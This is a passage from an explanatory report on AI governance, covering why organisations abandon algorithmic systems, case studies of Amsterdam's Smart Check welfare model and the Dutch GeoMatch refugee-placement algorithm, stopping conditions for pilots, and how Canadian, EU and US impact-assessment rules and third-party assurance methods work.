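The first row assumes that the rule would still catch 40% of the mistakes that remain after the policy change. A reformulated problem has to pass the same checks as the original. In this small office, even the version that continues payments would save less than the model costs, so the office should drop that version too.

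### Why organisations stop

Chappidi and Singh call a decision not to build a proposed system "non-development" and a decision to stop building or using one "abandonment". They collected cases from two sources to find out why organisations make these decisions.

One source was the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 described the organisation's response with a word such as "suspension" or "scrapped". Chappidi and Singh removed 52 of these, mostly because the case did not involve an AI system, or because the organisation had only changed the system or later brought it back. That left 91 cases from 2016 to 2025. The other source was a survey of 28 practitioners, who described 12 systems their organisations had abandoned and five they thought their organisations should have abandoned.

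| | Incident database | Practitioner survey |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 91 | 17, including 5 that continued |
| Ethical concerns played a part | 81 | 3 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise played a part | 4 | 9 |
| When the organisation stopped | 77 after deployment | 6 of the 12 while formulating the problem or collecting data |

The paper's text and tables are inconsistent on some other database counts. For example, the number of cases involving organisational problems is either 3 or 10. All three survey cases with ethical concerns were among the 12 that organisations actually abandoned, making up a quarter of them. Technical difficulties, such as missing data or poor performance, played a part in at least 14 of the 17 survey cases.

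The two sources differ so much because they select different cases. A system usually enters an incident database after it has publicly upset someone. A team that drops an idea for lack of data doesn't get news coverage, but its members may mention the decision in a survey.

Suppose organisations abandon 900 systems before launch and 100 after, and ethical concerns play a part in 90 of the first group and 30 of the second. Ethical concerns then play a part in 12% of all abandoned systems. If journalists report 27 of those 30 launched systems and only three of the other 70, a database built from their reports will show ethical concerns in 90% of cases, and every case will have ended after launch. So the figure of 85% stopped after deployment doesn't mean that organisations usually stop too late. The survey is also biased, because Chappidi and Singh recruited through professional networks, and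 respondents may not know about ethical objections to their own work or want to report them.

Stated reasons can also mislead. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, worried about misinformation, but the university's spokesperson gave only the cost of running it as a reason for taking it offline. Chappidi and Singh suggest using cost as an argument, since an organisation that ignores an ethical objection may listen if someone adds up the likely lawsuits and maintenance bills. But once cost is the official reason for rejecting a system, a cheaper version of it may seem to answer the objection.

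Few of the practitioners had a formal process for deciding whether to build. Two teams reached model training without reliable labels. Another respondent warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did have a formal process, and followed it for four years. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them on data it could not legally share.

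A caseworker normally looks through each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to do the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

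The designers were careful. They chose a type of model that let staff see how it reached its results, and limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the tool in the Algorithm Register, the city carried out data protection and human rights assessments, trained staff not to trust the model too much, and had an employee check each flag before any investigation. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's own privacy bodies approved the project.

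The Participation Council, a group of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others that advises the city, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It also called the algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued with the experiment.

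#### Finding and correcting bias

The city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated those it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Whether the model was fair depended on how one counted the errors. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
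|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the third measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be investigated needlessly, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

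To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. They did the opposite for applications that had not. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But it still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

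#### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model to test whether it treated applicants without bias and whether it found cases worth investigating better than caseworkers did. It failed both tests. The model flagged more people than before instead of fewer, and was no better at picking the right ones. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

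The accounts disagree about how the city made the comparison. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the model only with how caseworkers had performed earlier, which is weaker evidence.

The project team asked for about 12 more months to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

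#### Was the problem wrong, or did the testing work?

The city arguably should never have chosen this problem. The model learned from earlier investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were subjective. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse suspects this mismatch led the city to set the cut-off for a flag too low. An assessor could have noticed the mismatch before anyone trained a model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

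The Participation Council's 3% figure is a weaker argument against the model than it seems. The model searched for any major error, not just fraud, and caseworkers were already screening every application for such errors. If fraud is too rare to justify using the model, it may also be too rare to justify the caseworkers' screening.

The other reading is that the city tried something uncertain on a small scale, learned that it did not work, and stopped. Nobody discussing the project in 2019 could have predicted that the bias would reverse. If the projected savings were realistic, a working model would have repaid the €535,000 in under three months, so even a modest chance of success was worth the money.

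The pilot was too small to settle some of what it tested. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a relative difference of 22%. The margin of error on that 2.2-point gap would be about 3 points either way, so the gap could be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take about four times as many applications, which is roughly what the team's extra year would have provided. But the city would have had to keep investigating real people during that year. The reversal by nationality may be more reliable, since Lighthouse calls that gap substantial.

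Both readings are partly right, because they concern different decisions. The failed pilot does not prove that the formulation was hopeless, since a higher cut-off would probably have fixed the excess of flags. The pilot also could not show whether looking for errors was the best use of the city's money, because both of its criteria presupposed that goal. The city tested the model carefully, but it should have debated the goal first. The Participation Council had objected to the whole project more than a year before the pilot. Members of the elected city council heard about it only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, later wondered whether the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person.

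### GeoMatch

COA, the Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers, went ahead with an algorithm called GeoMatch despite written warnings. The algorithm estimates where in the Netherlands a refugee family is most likely to find work. COA has worked on it since 2021 with the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford and ETH Zurich. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 35 documents that public bodies released after freedom of information requests.

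The agency would have had to choose a region for every family even if GeoMatch had not been built. According to *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration*, by J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, earlier studies show that a refugee's first location affects how well they integrate. Staff used to recommend a region after an interview. Now GeoMatch suggests three of the country's 35 labour market regions, staff can add up to three more, and a separate official chooses.

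The technical documentation counts a placement as a success if at least one member of the family does any paid work in the first 12 months after moving in, even for a day. By contrast, one monitor by the Dutch statistics office defines employment as at least 12 hours a week for six months. (COA's entry in the Algorithm Register's *Promising Link with GeoMatch* also lists taxable income as a target.)

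Counting only whether someone in the family works can disadvantage the second earner. Suppose a husband has a 50% chance of finding a job in one region and his wife 10%, while in another region their chances are 40% and 24%. If the chances are independent, at least one of them finds work with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 55% in the first region and 1 − (0.6 × 0.76) = 54.4% in the second. GeoMatch's target therefore favours the first region, although the couple would on average hold more jobs in the second (0.64 against 0.60). Strasser Ceballos and Kern (2025) simulated GeoMatch with German survey data and found that the gains differed substantially when they prioritised social instead of economic integration.

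In March 2024 the consultancy Berenschot pointed out that country of birth and language can reveal ethnicity or religion. In an audit that year, Deloitte raised the concern that the model was "fed more than it needs". Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* quotes one of the reports as finding that some variables clearly related to ethnicity and created "a high risk of discrimination". The pilot went ahead, and the university says that COA intends to expand it. In its register entry, COA promises monthly checks for discrimination and other unintended effects.

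These documents establish a risk, but they don't show that GeoMatch has harmed anyone. Alajak and colleagues had no data on what happened to the families and did not interview refugees or caseworkers. Some of their inferences are also weak. They treat the strong influence of a "male" variable on the predictions, and the absence of a "female" one, as a sign of bias against women. But a single yes-or-no variable records both sexes, and a strong influence does not show which sex it favours, or where.

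The warnings were reason enough to impose conditions. One possible condition was to leave out sensitive predictors such as religion and ethnicity, which the lab had already estimated would reduce the projected gain from €5.3 million a year to €4.5 million. COA could have accepted that condition and kept about 85% of the benefit. COA says it uses data on ethnicity and religion only to check for bias. If so, it has already accepted the smaller gain, but the problem Berenschot raised with country of birth and language remains.

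### Who should decide

In *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami and colleagues used interviews and design activities to study power inside US public agencies and how those agencies decide whether to create or adopt AI tools. According to Chappidi and Singh's summary, pressure from outside organisations was a critical influence, and employees with more institutional power were disconnected from front-line workers' concerns.

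Alajak and colleagues suspect that outside pressure also shaped GeoMatch, and that COA, faced with a housing shortage and political attacks, wanted a quick solution that looked legitimate. The documents don't state this, but COA's list of project partners named the lab, the statistics office and Deloitte, and left out refugees, the municipalities that would receive them, and refugee organisations.

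In Amsterdam, the people who had worked on Smart Check wanted to continue, but the politician responsible for the result stopped it. He said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Unlike a project manager, an official who must answer to the public has this reason to stop a project, although fear of criticism can also make officials too cautious.

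The director of the benefits office should decide whether to build the system, rather than the project manager or the vendor. Caseworkers and claimants should send their advice straight to the director, so that the project team can't soften it. A legal officer should be able to block a design that breaks the law.

Giving every affected group a veto as well could block many sound projects. If five groups each had a veto, and each independently rejected 10% of sound projects, only 59% would survive. Paul de Koning, who managed Smart Check's pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported the project.

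Advice is easy to ignore when the advisers have no veto, which is another reason for the office to publish it along with its replies. Otherwise, objections can go unmentioned. For example, Goelzer's (2024) notice about Smart Check, *Slimme Check*, credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use but does not mention that the council advised the city to stop.

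### Stopping conditions

A stopping condition is a result that will pause or end a project, agreed before anyone sees the results. Smart Check's team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, and the pilot had its two criteria. But the published accounts give no figure for how much bias was too much, or how much better than a caseworker the model had to be. When the results were poor, the team asked for another year.

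Suppose the national agency tries out its model for mistakes on the form, using it to decide whom to phone. It could agree on these conditions:

| If this happens | The agency will |
|---|---|
| After 2,000 calls with each method, the model has not found clearly more mistakes than the simple rule | Keep the rule and drop the model |
| The model does worse than the rule for any group on a list drawn up beforehand | Pause and find out why |
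| Anyone uses a score to delay or refuse a payment | Pause the same day |
| Nobody has decided to extend the pilot after six months | End it |

The pilot needs enough calls to test the first condition. The agency expects the model to find about 17 mistakes per 100 calls and the rule about 12. With 2,000 calls each, it could measure that 5-point difference to within about 2 points either way, at a cost of $60,000. With 200 calls each, the margin would be about 7 points, and the pilot could easily be inconclusive.

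The second condition is there because an average can hide harm. J-PAL describes a plan to test GeoMatch in a randomised trial and adopt it if the evaluation succeeds. COA's goal was to raise employment by 4 percentage points in the first year. If employment rose by 6 points among three quarters of families and fell by 2 points among the rest, the average gain would be 4 points and GeoMatch would meet the goal. Measuring the effect on small groups requires a longer trial, or the agency may mistake chance differences for real ones.

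For the same reason, the agency should decide in advance when it will check the statistics. If staff compare two equally good methods ten times during a pilot and stop at the first difference that passes the usual 5% test, they will stop by mistake about one time in five. The third condition needs no such schedule, because a single suspended payment shows that someone is using the model for a purpose the agency never approved.

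The last condition ends the pilot by default, so anyone who wants to continue it has to make the case again using the results. Without an end date, a pilot can become permanent just because nobody reviews it.

### Reopening a decision

A refusal, like an approval, should state what it depends on. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions for revisiting an abandoned system and keep them up to date. Many of their survey respondents expected to return to their projects, given "more time" or "better employee bandwidth". Returning makes sense if the project stopped for lack of staff, but more staff will not help if the data can't support the prediction.

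The condition for reconsidering a rejected project should therefore match the reason it was rejected. The benefits office turned down its fraud model because it had no trustworthy examples to learn from. At 500 randomly chosen applications a year, its investigators would need about a decade to find even 50 cases of fraud. The office would have reason to reconsider if several agencies pooled their random investigations, but not if a vendor merely offered a better algorithm.

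Rejected systems often come back in another form. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later continued in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City, then appointed a new board to oversee it years later. HireVue removed facial analysis from its job-screening software and kept the rest, which may have been a sensible reformulation. In three of the survey's 12 abandoned projects, the organisation had found it cheaper or easier to buy a system or have someone else build it. An office should therefore record a refusal under the system's purpose rather than the product's name, so that staff can find the earlier objections if someone later proposes buying a similar system.

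An office that stops a project should also examine whatever continues in the system's place. When Amsterdam shelved Smart Check, it went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis found was biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center. The official who stops a project could set a date for that review in the same announcement.

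## What laws and standards require, and how outsiders can check

An office that debates the problem, compares alternatives and sets stopping conditions before hiring anyone does more than most laws require. Binding rules mostly set the deadline for assessing risks shortly before a system goes into use. The guides that start the assessment when the problem is formulated are voluntary.

The main binding rules are Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, and the US government's rules for its own agencies. The voluntary guides are the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, the Map function in the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025.

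The table applies each of them to a benefits office that hires a contractor in January to build a fraud model. The contractor starts training the model on claimants' records in March and delivers it in September, and the office begins using it in November.

| Instrument | When the assessment is due | Deadline in the example | Can it end in "do not build"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AIA | Before production, with a first version at the start of design | November (first version in January) | No score forbids a system |
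| HUDERIA (voluntary) | During planning, then repeatedly | Before January | Yes, if AI is the wrong approach |
| NIST's Map function (voluntary) | Before the decision to design, develop or deploy | Before January | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (voluntary) | When the organisation decides | The office's choice | Only if the organisation's own rules allow it |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Before high-risk use of personal data | Before March | Yes, because a regulator can ban the processing |
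| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Throughout development, with testing finished before sale or use | September | It can stop a system that is too risky, but not a poor choice of problem |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Before first use | November | Not by itself |
| US federal rules | Before deployment | November | They can stop use, but not development |

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to software that makes decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests, or helps federal staff make them. It requires a department to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before such a system goes into production. The Directive does not cover systems in a test environment, so a department can choose a problem, sign a contract and train a model before the assessment is due.

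According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments should complete its questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase, then again before production to check that the answers still describe the system. They must also consult their lawyers at the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything. But they only have to publish the final version of the questionnaire, so outsiders may not be able to tell what the first version contained or whether it existed.

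The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes made senior officials more accountable and gave departments more space in the questionnaire to explain a system's effects. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting NIST's framework to Canada, notes that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

#### A worked score

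The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department first deducts 15% from its risk score if it has earned at least 80% of the mitigation points. It then divides the risk score by 169 to find the impact level. Level I runs to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%.

Suppose the benefits office assesses a fraud model that suspends payments automatically, and its answers produce these invented scores:

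| Risk area | Maximum | Office's score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
| Total | 169 | 94 |

The system's risk score is 94 out of 169 (56%), which puts it at Level III. If the office earns 62 mitigation points (81%), the score falls to 79.9 (47%) and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points (79%), the score is not reduced and the system stays at Level III.

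That one point could change how much human oversight the system needs. In the Directive's 2023 version, a human has to make the final decision at Level III, and the department's most senior official has to approve the system. At Level II, the software may decide without direct human involvement, and the system needs no special approval. The requirements still vary by level, including those for human involvement.

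Missing information can have the same effect, because the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know which is right. If the office could not yet answer questions that account for 10 of its 94 points, it would score 84, or just under 50%, and reach Level II without any mitigation. Early assessments are the most likely to contain unknown answers, so this rule makes them understate risk. The second assessment can correct this, but by then the office has a finished model. It would be safer to score a question as high risk until the department knows the answer.

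Adding up the points can also hide severe effects on people, because low scores for data and software can offset high scores for impact and decision. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and zero in every other category, would have 60 points, or 36%, and reach only Level II, though no real system is likely to score like that.

The questionnaire covers the reasons for automating a decision, but no score would show that the office's confusing form causes more wrong payments than fraud does. A system can go ahead even at Level IV, though the 2023 version requires approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

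The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding a list of unacceptable uses and a question about whether a system's effectiveness in meeting people's needs outweighs its potential impacts. It also proposed that a senior official approve each Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), which the current instructions do require.

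### Guides that start with the problem

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. Its committee on AI adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024 to support the Council's treaty on AI. Governments can adapt the method or use another one. HUDERIA begins with an analysis of the problem and the system's context, including whether AI is the right approach and whether the public had a say in how the problem was defined.

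The organisation then consults affected people and rates each possible harm by how serious it would be, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible and how likely it is. Finally, it plans how to avoid or reduce the harms, and repeats the process as the system changes.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In Map, an organisation describes a system's purpose, setting, benefits, costs and likely effects on people, and considers construct validity. By the end of Map, it should know enough for "an initial go/no-go decision about whether to design, develop, or deploy" the system. The framework doesn't explicitly mention non-AI alternatives until Manage, so a team that stopped after Map could miss them.

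ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is less definite about when to stop. It advises organisations to decide when they will assess systems, which uses they will treat as sensitive or restricted, and who will approve the results. An organisation can therefore require early assessment before any contract, or let assessment wait until launch. The standard contains guidance rather than requirements, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard that organisations can be certified against.

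Any of the three could lead the benefits office to discuss underpayments before January, but the office doesn't have to use them unless a law, contract or funder requires it to.

### Data protection law

Among the binding rules, the GDPR sets the earliest firm deadline in the example. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. Training a model on claimants' records already uses personal data, so the office cannot wait until launch to do the assessment.

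The organisation must describe what it will do with the data and why, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and say how it will reduce those risks. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people concerned.

Whether the necessity test covers the choice of problem depends largely on how the office states its purpose. A clearer form may reduce wrong payments without a model that searches every claimant's records, but it no longer counts as an alternative if the stated purpose is to find fraud. An assessor should therefore test necessity against the original goal, rather than a version that already assumes a fraud model.

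If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection regulator before going ahead. The regulator can give advice or use its other powers, including banning the processing. This consultation can stop a project, but it usually depends on the organisation admitting that it can't reduce the risk enough. The GDPR does not require organisations to publish these assessments, which makes them hard for outsiders to check.

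### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between a system's provider, which develops it or has it developed, and its deployer, which uses it. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. They have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system against measures and thresholds they set beforehand.

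This could improve a fraud model considerably. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through the system's design or development, or by providing technical information. It would not require a contractor to point out that underpayments are more common than fraud, because no change to a fraud model would fix underpayments.

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe:

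- how they will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups it could affect, and what harm it could do them
- how humans will oversee it
- what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The duty applies to the system's first use. This timing makes sense because many deployers buy finished products and know more about the staff and procedures around a system once they are ready to use it. But the office in the example could meet the deadline in November, ten months after committing to a fraud model. It must notify the authority that supervises the market of the results but does not need its approval. For the assessment to influence the choice of problem, the office would have to start it before inviting bids.

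Article 5 of the Act bans certain uses of AI outright, such as using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. These bans apply whatever an assessment finds, but they cover only a small share of the uses an organisation might propose.

#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

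| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets public benefits | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other Annex III systems already on the market before December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later.

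The delay, which Orrick reports was partly caused by problems with technical standards, gives companies and standards bodies more time. It also gives public bodies a reason to buy early. An office that began using a fraud model in November 2027 would have until August 2030 to meet the high-risk rules. Because the model's first use would be long past by then, it is unclear how Article 27 would apply.

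According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the Omnibus also made fundamental rights impact assessments easier for deployers. It expanded organisations' legal right to use sensitive data to detect bias when strictly necessary. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Article 27 still applies to first use, so none of these changes moves the assessment closer to problem formulation.

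### US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, applies the main safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its cost, and the results of an independent review. An official must also accept the risk in writing. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the safeguards to their existing systems, and must stop using systems that do not comply unless they grant a waiver.

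The rules therefore give an agency a way to stop using a harmful system, but they don't require it to assess the idea before paying someone to build it. They also depend on the agency's own decision that a system is high-impact.

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) studied how that decision affects what the public learns. Agencies publish an annual list of their AI uses, which grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. The researchers matched entries across years by their identifiers, titles and descriptions, because the lists had no permanent identification numbers.

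Of 272 uses that agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44, or about one in six, fell outside the new high-impact category in 2025. The agencies no longer had to report whether those 44 uses had an impact assessment, monitoring or a way to appeal. Most gave no reason for the change, or only a template sentence.

Some of the 44 may have been reclassified correctly, since the government had replaced two categories with one and an agency may have changed how it used a system. But without a specific reason, an outsider can't tell a correction from an attempt to avoid the rules.

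### How assessments fail

In *Assembling Accountability*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2021) examined impact assessments in fields such as environmental protection and privacy to draw lessons for AI assessments. They argue that an assessment holds an organisation accountable only if the organisation must answer to a forum, such as a regulator or court, that can question its account and demand changes. They list ten parts of an assessment process, including who carries it out, when it happens, whether the public can see it, and how people can get redress.

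They also separate impacts from harms. An impact is something that assessors have agreed to measure, while a harm is what happens to someone. The benefits office might record the impact as a payment suspended for 14 days, while the harm to the family could be losing its home. If the office measures only how long payments are suspended, its assessment can be accurate but omit the eviction.

#### Late or missing assessments

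Canada's early experience shows that a legal requirement may not be enough. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that departments had submitted only one algorithmic impact assessment by then, and it came from the Treasury Board itself. The Department of National Defence had skipped an assessment. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted only 18 published assessments.

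That figure is not directly comparable with the 409 systems in the government's first AI register, published in November 2025, because the two counts come from different dates and the Directive does not cover every kind of AI. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that the 409 systems belonged to 42 institutions and that 86% were for internal use. Comparing the figure with only the other 14%, about 57 systems, would also be wrong, because a tool that only staff use can still help to decide someone's claim.

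The true compliance rate is therefore unclear. If each register entry stated whether the Directive applied and linked to the assessment, anyone could count how many assessments were missing.

#### Assessing one's own work

Project teams know their system best, but they have reasons to want it approved. The AIA depends on the department's own answers, although higher-impact systems also need a peer review. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments often oversaw the early assessments, and that people without a background in law or social effects may have been poorly equipped to do them. Involving staff from other fields seems to have improved the assessments. Those staff can still share the department's interest in going ahead, so a mixed team does not replace an outside reviewer.

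#### Box-ticking

A form with fixed answers makes departments easier to compare, but it can leave little room for a problem its designers didn't expect. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) for a Canadian system that sorts visa applications by risk. They describe the questionnaire as largely preset questions, many answered with a yes or no or a point on a scale.

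The researchers compared the assessment with discussions among visa applicants on Reddit. Applicants tried to work out from one another's cases how the government made its decisions. They also described waiting and uncertainty as harms in themselves, with effects on their families and plans. The assessment did not adequately capture these harms. An assessor can learn from such posts that waiting should be listed as a harm, although Reddit users are not typical of all applicants and their posts can't establish that the software caused any particular delay.

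A completed field may also contain little information. In the US inventories, agencies left fewer required answers blank over time. But Das and colleagues found that agencies often named who could review or correct a system's output without explaining how that person would weigh it against other evidence. Agencies reported established training for operators in fewer than one in five high-impact uses.

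Government-wide totals can also mislead, because an apparent trend may reflect how one agency fills in the form. For four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both 2024 and 2025, one agency supplied 89% of the answers that newly appeared, and another accounted for 84% of those that disappeared.

### How an outsider can judge an assessment

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for reviewers outside the team that builds or uses a system. It uses "assurance" to mean a review of both how people made a system and what resulted. Reviewers identify who was responsible for each stage, interview them, collect documents, data and code, grade the work, and write a report with recommendations. Among other things, they ask leaders whether they formally assessed the system's value and which non-AI alternatives they considered.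 They ask designers how they turned the real-world problem into an AI problem.

The first part of the grading covers the system's value and the problem formulation, in nine categories. Two of them show what the grades mean:

| Grade | Turning the goal into a technical task | Considering alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | The team did not deliberately consider how to do it | The team considered neither the existing approach nor simpler non-AI options |
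| Basic | It considered a few ways, in little depth | It considered the existing approach as a baseline |
| Intermediate | It considered enough ways, in some depth, but did too little preliminary work to understand the implications | It also considered some simple non-AI options, in limited depth |
| Industry-leading | It considered enough ways in great depth, and did preliminary work before choosing | It considered enough non-AI options in great depth |

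These grades cover only the process, and reviewers grade the outcome separately. Separate grades are useful in a case like the benefits office, which could earn a high grade for its process because it compared a model for mistakes on the form with three alternatives. If the office built the model anyway, the outcome would deserve no more than "basic", because the model would beat current practice but none of the alternatives.

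The whole system then receives one of four overall ratings. The lowest means the reviewers did not have enough access to carry out the evaluation. This rule is useful because a company can't get a neutral result by withholding its records. But the method gives every category equal weight, so a reader who looks only at the overall rating could miss a fatal flaw in the problem formulation. The report should state any such flaw at the top.

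#### Early tests of the method

The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already stopped using it. The researchers interviewed four employees. One said the project came from the firm's eagerness to be seen working on AI, and another said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". The firm had not adequately consulted the intended users at the start, and those users received the tool poorly in testing.

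The other system, which was still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people, one of whom wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three teams had worked on the system, and staff struggled to remember early decisions. This is a practical reason to review a problem formulation while the people who chose it are still there.

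Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also heard a ten-minute presentation of the method. They mostly thought it was comprehensive and usable, but some warned that reviewers could reach different judgements. Terms such as "enough" and "great depth" can easily be read in different ways. Two reviewers could test for this by grading the same project separately and then comparing their answers.

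This is encouraging evidence that the interviews can uncover problems, but it does not show that the method makes systems safer. The researchers looked back at projects already under way and used the first to help design the grades. They did not interview anyone affected by either system or collect data on how the systems performed. PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the research.

The rubric also needs correcting. It gives the top grade for the outcome of consultation only to teams that ignored all the input they received, which is presumably the opposite of what the researchers meant.

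The largest obstacle to outside review may be persuading companies to take part. One expert could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to it. Kim and colleagues suggest that, if money is short, reviews concentrate on the earliest stage, when they cost less and can prevent more waste. A public agency could require companies to give reviewers access as a condition of its contracts.

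#### Checking from public documents

Journalists, community groups and members of the public will rarely get interviews, but they can check several things on paper:

- **The date.** An assessment completed after the office signed its contract cannot have influenced the choice of problem.
- **The alternatives.** A sentence saying that the office "considered other options" is much weaker than a comparison of their costs and effects.
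- **The harms.** The assessment should describe what could happen to people, such as losing a home, as well as what the system could do wrong.
- **The changes.** If a system moved to a lower risk category, the office should explain what changed in the system or the rules.
- **The decision.** The document should name the person who approved the project, and state what would have led that person to reject it.

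If the answers are missing, an outsider can ask for the first version of the assessment, the tender and the minutes of the meeting where the project was approved. Public bodies in many countries must respond to such requests, as Dutch authorities did with GeoMatch.

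## General-purpose models, which have no single problem

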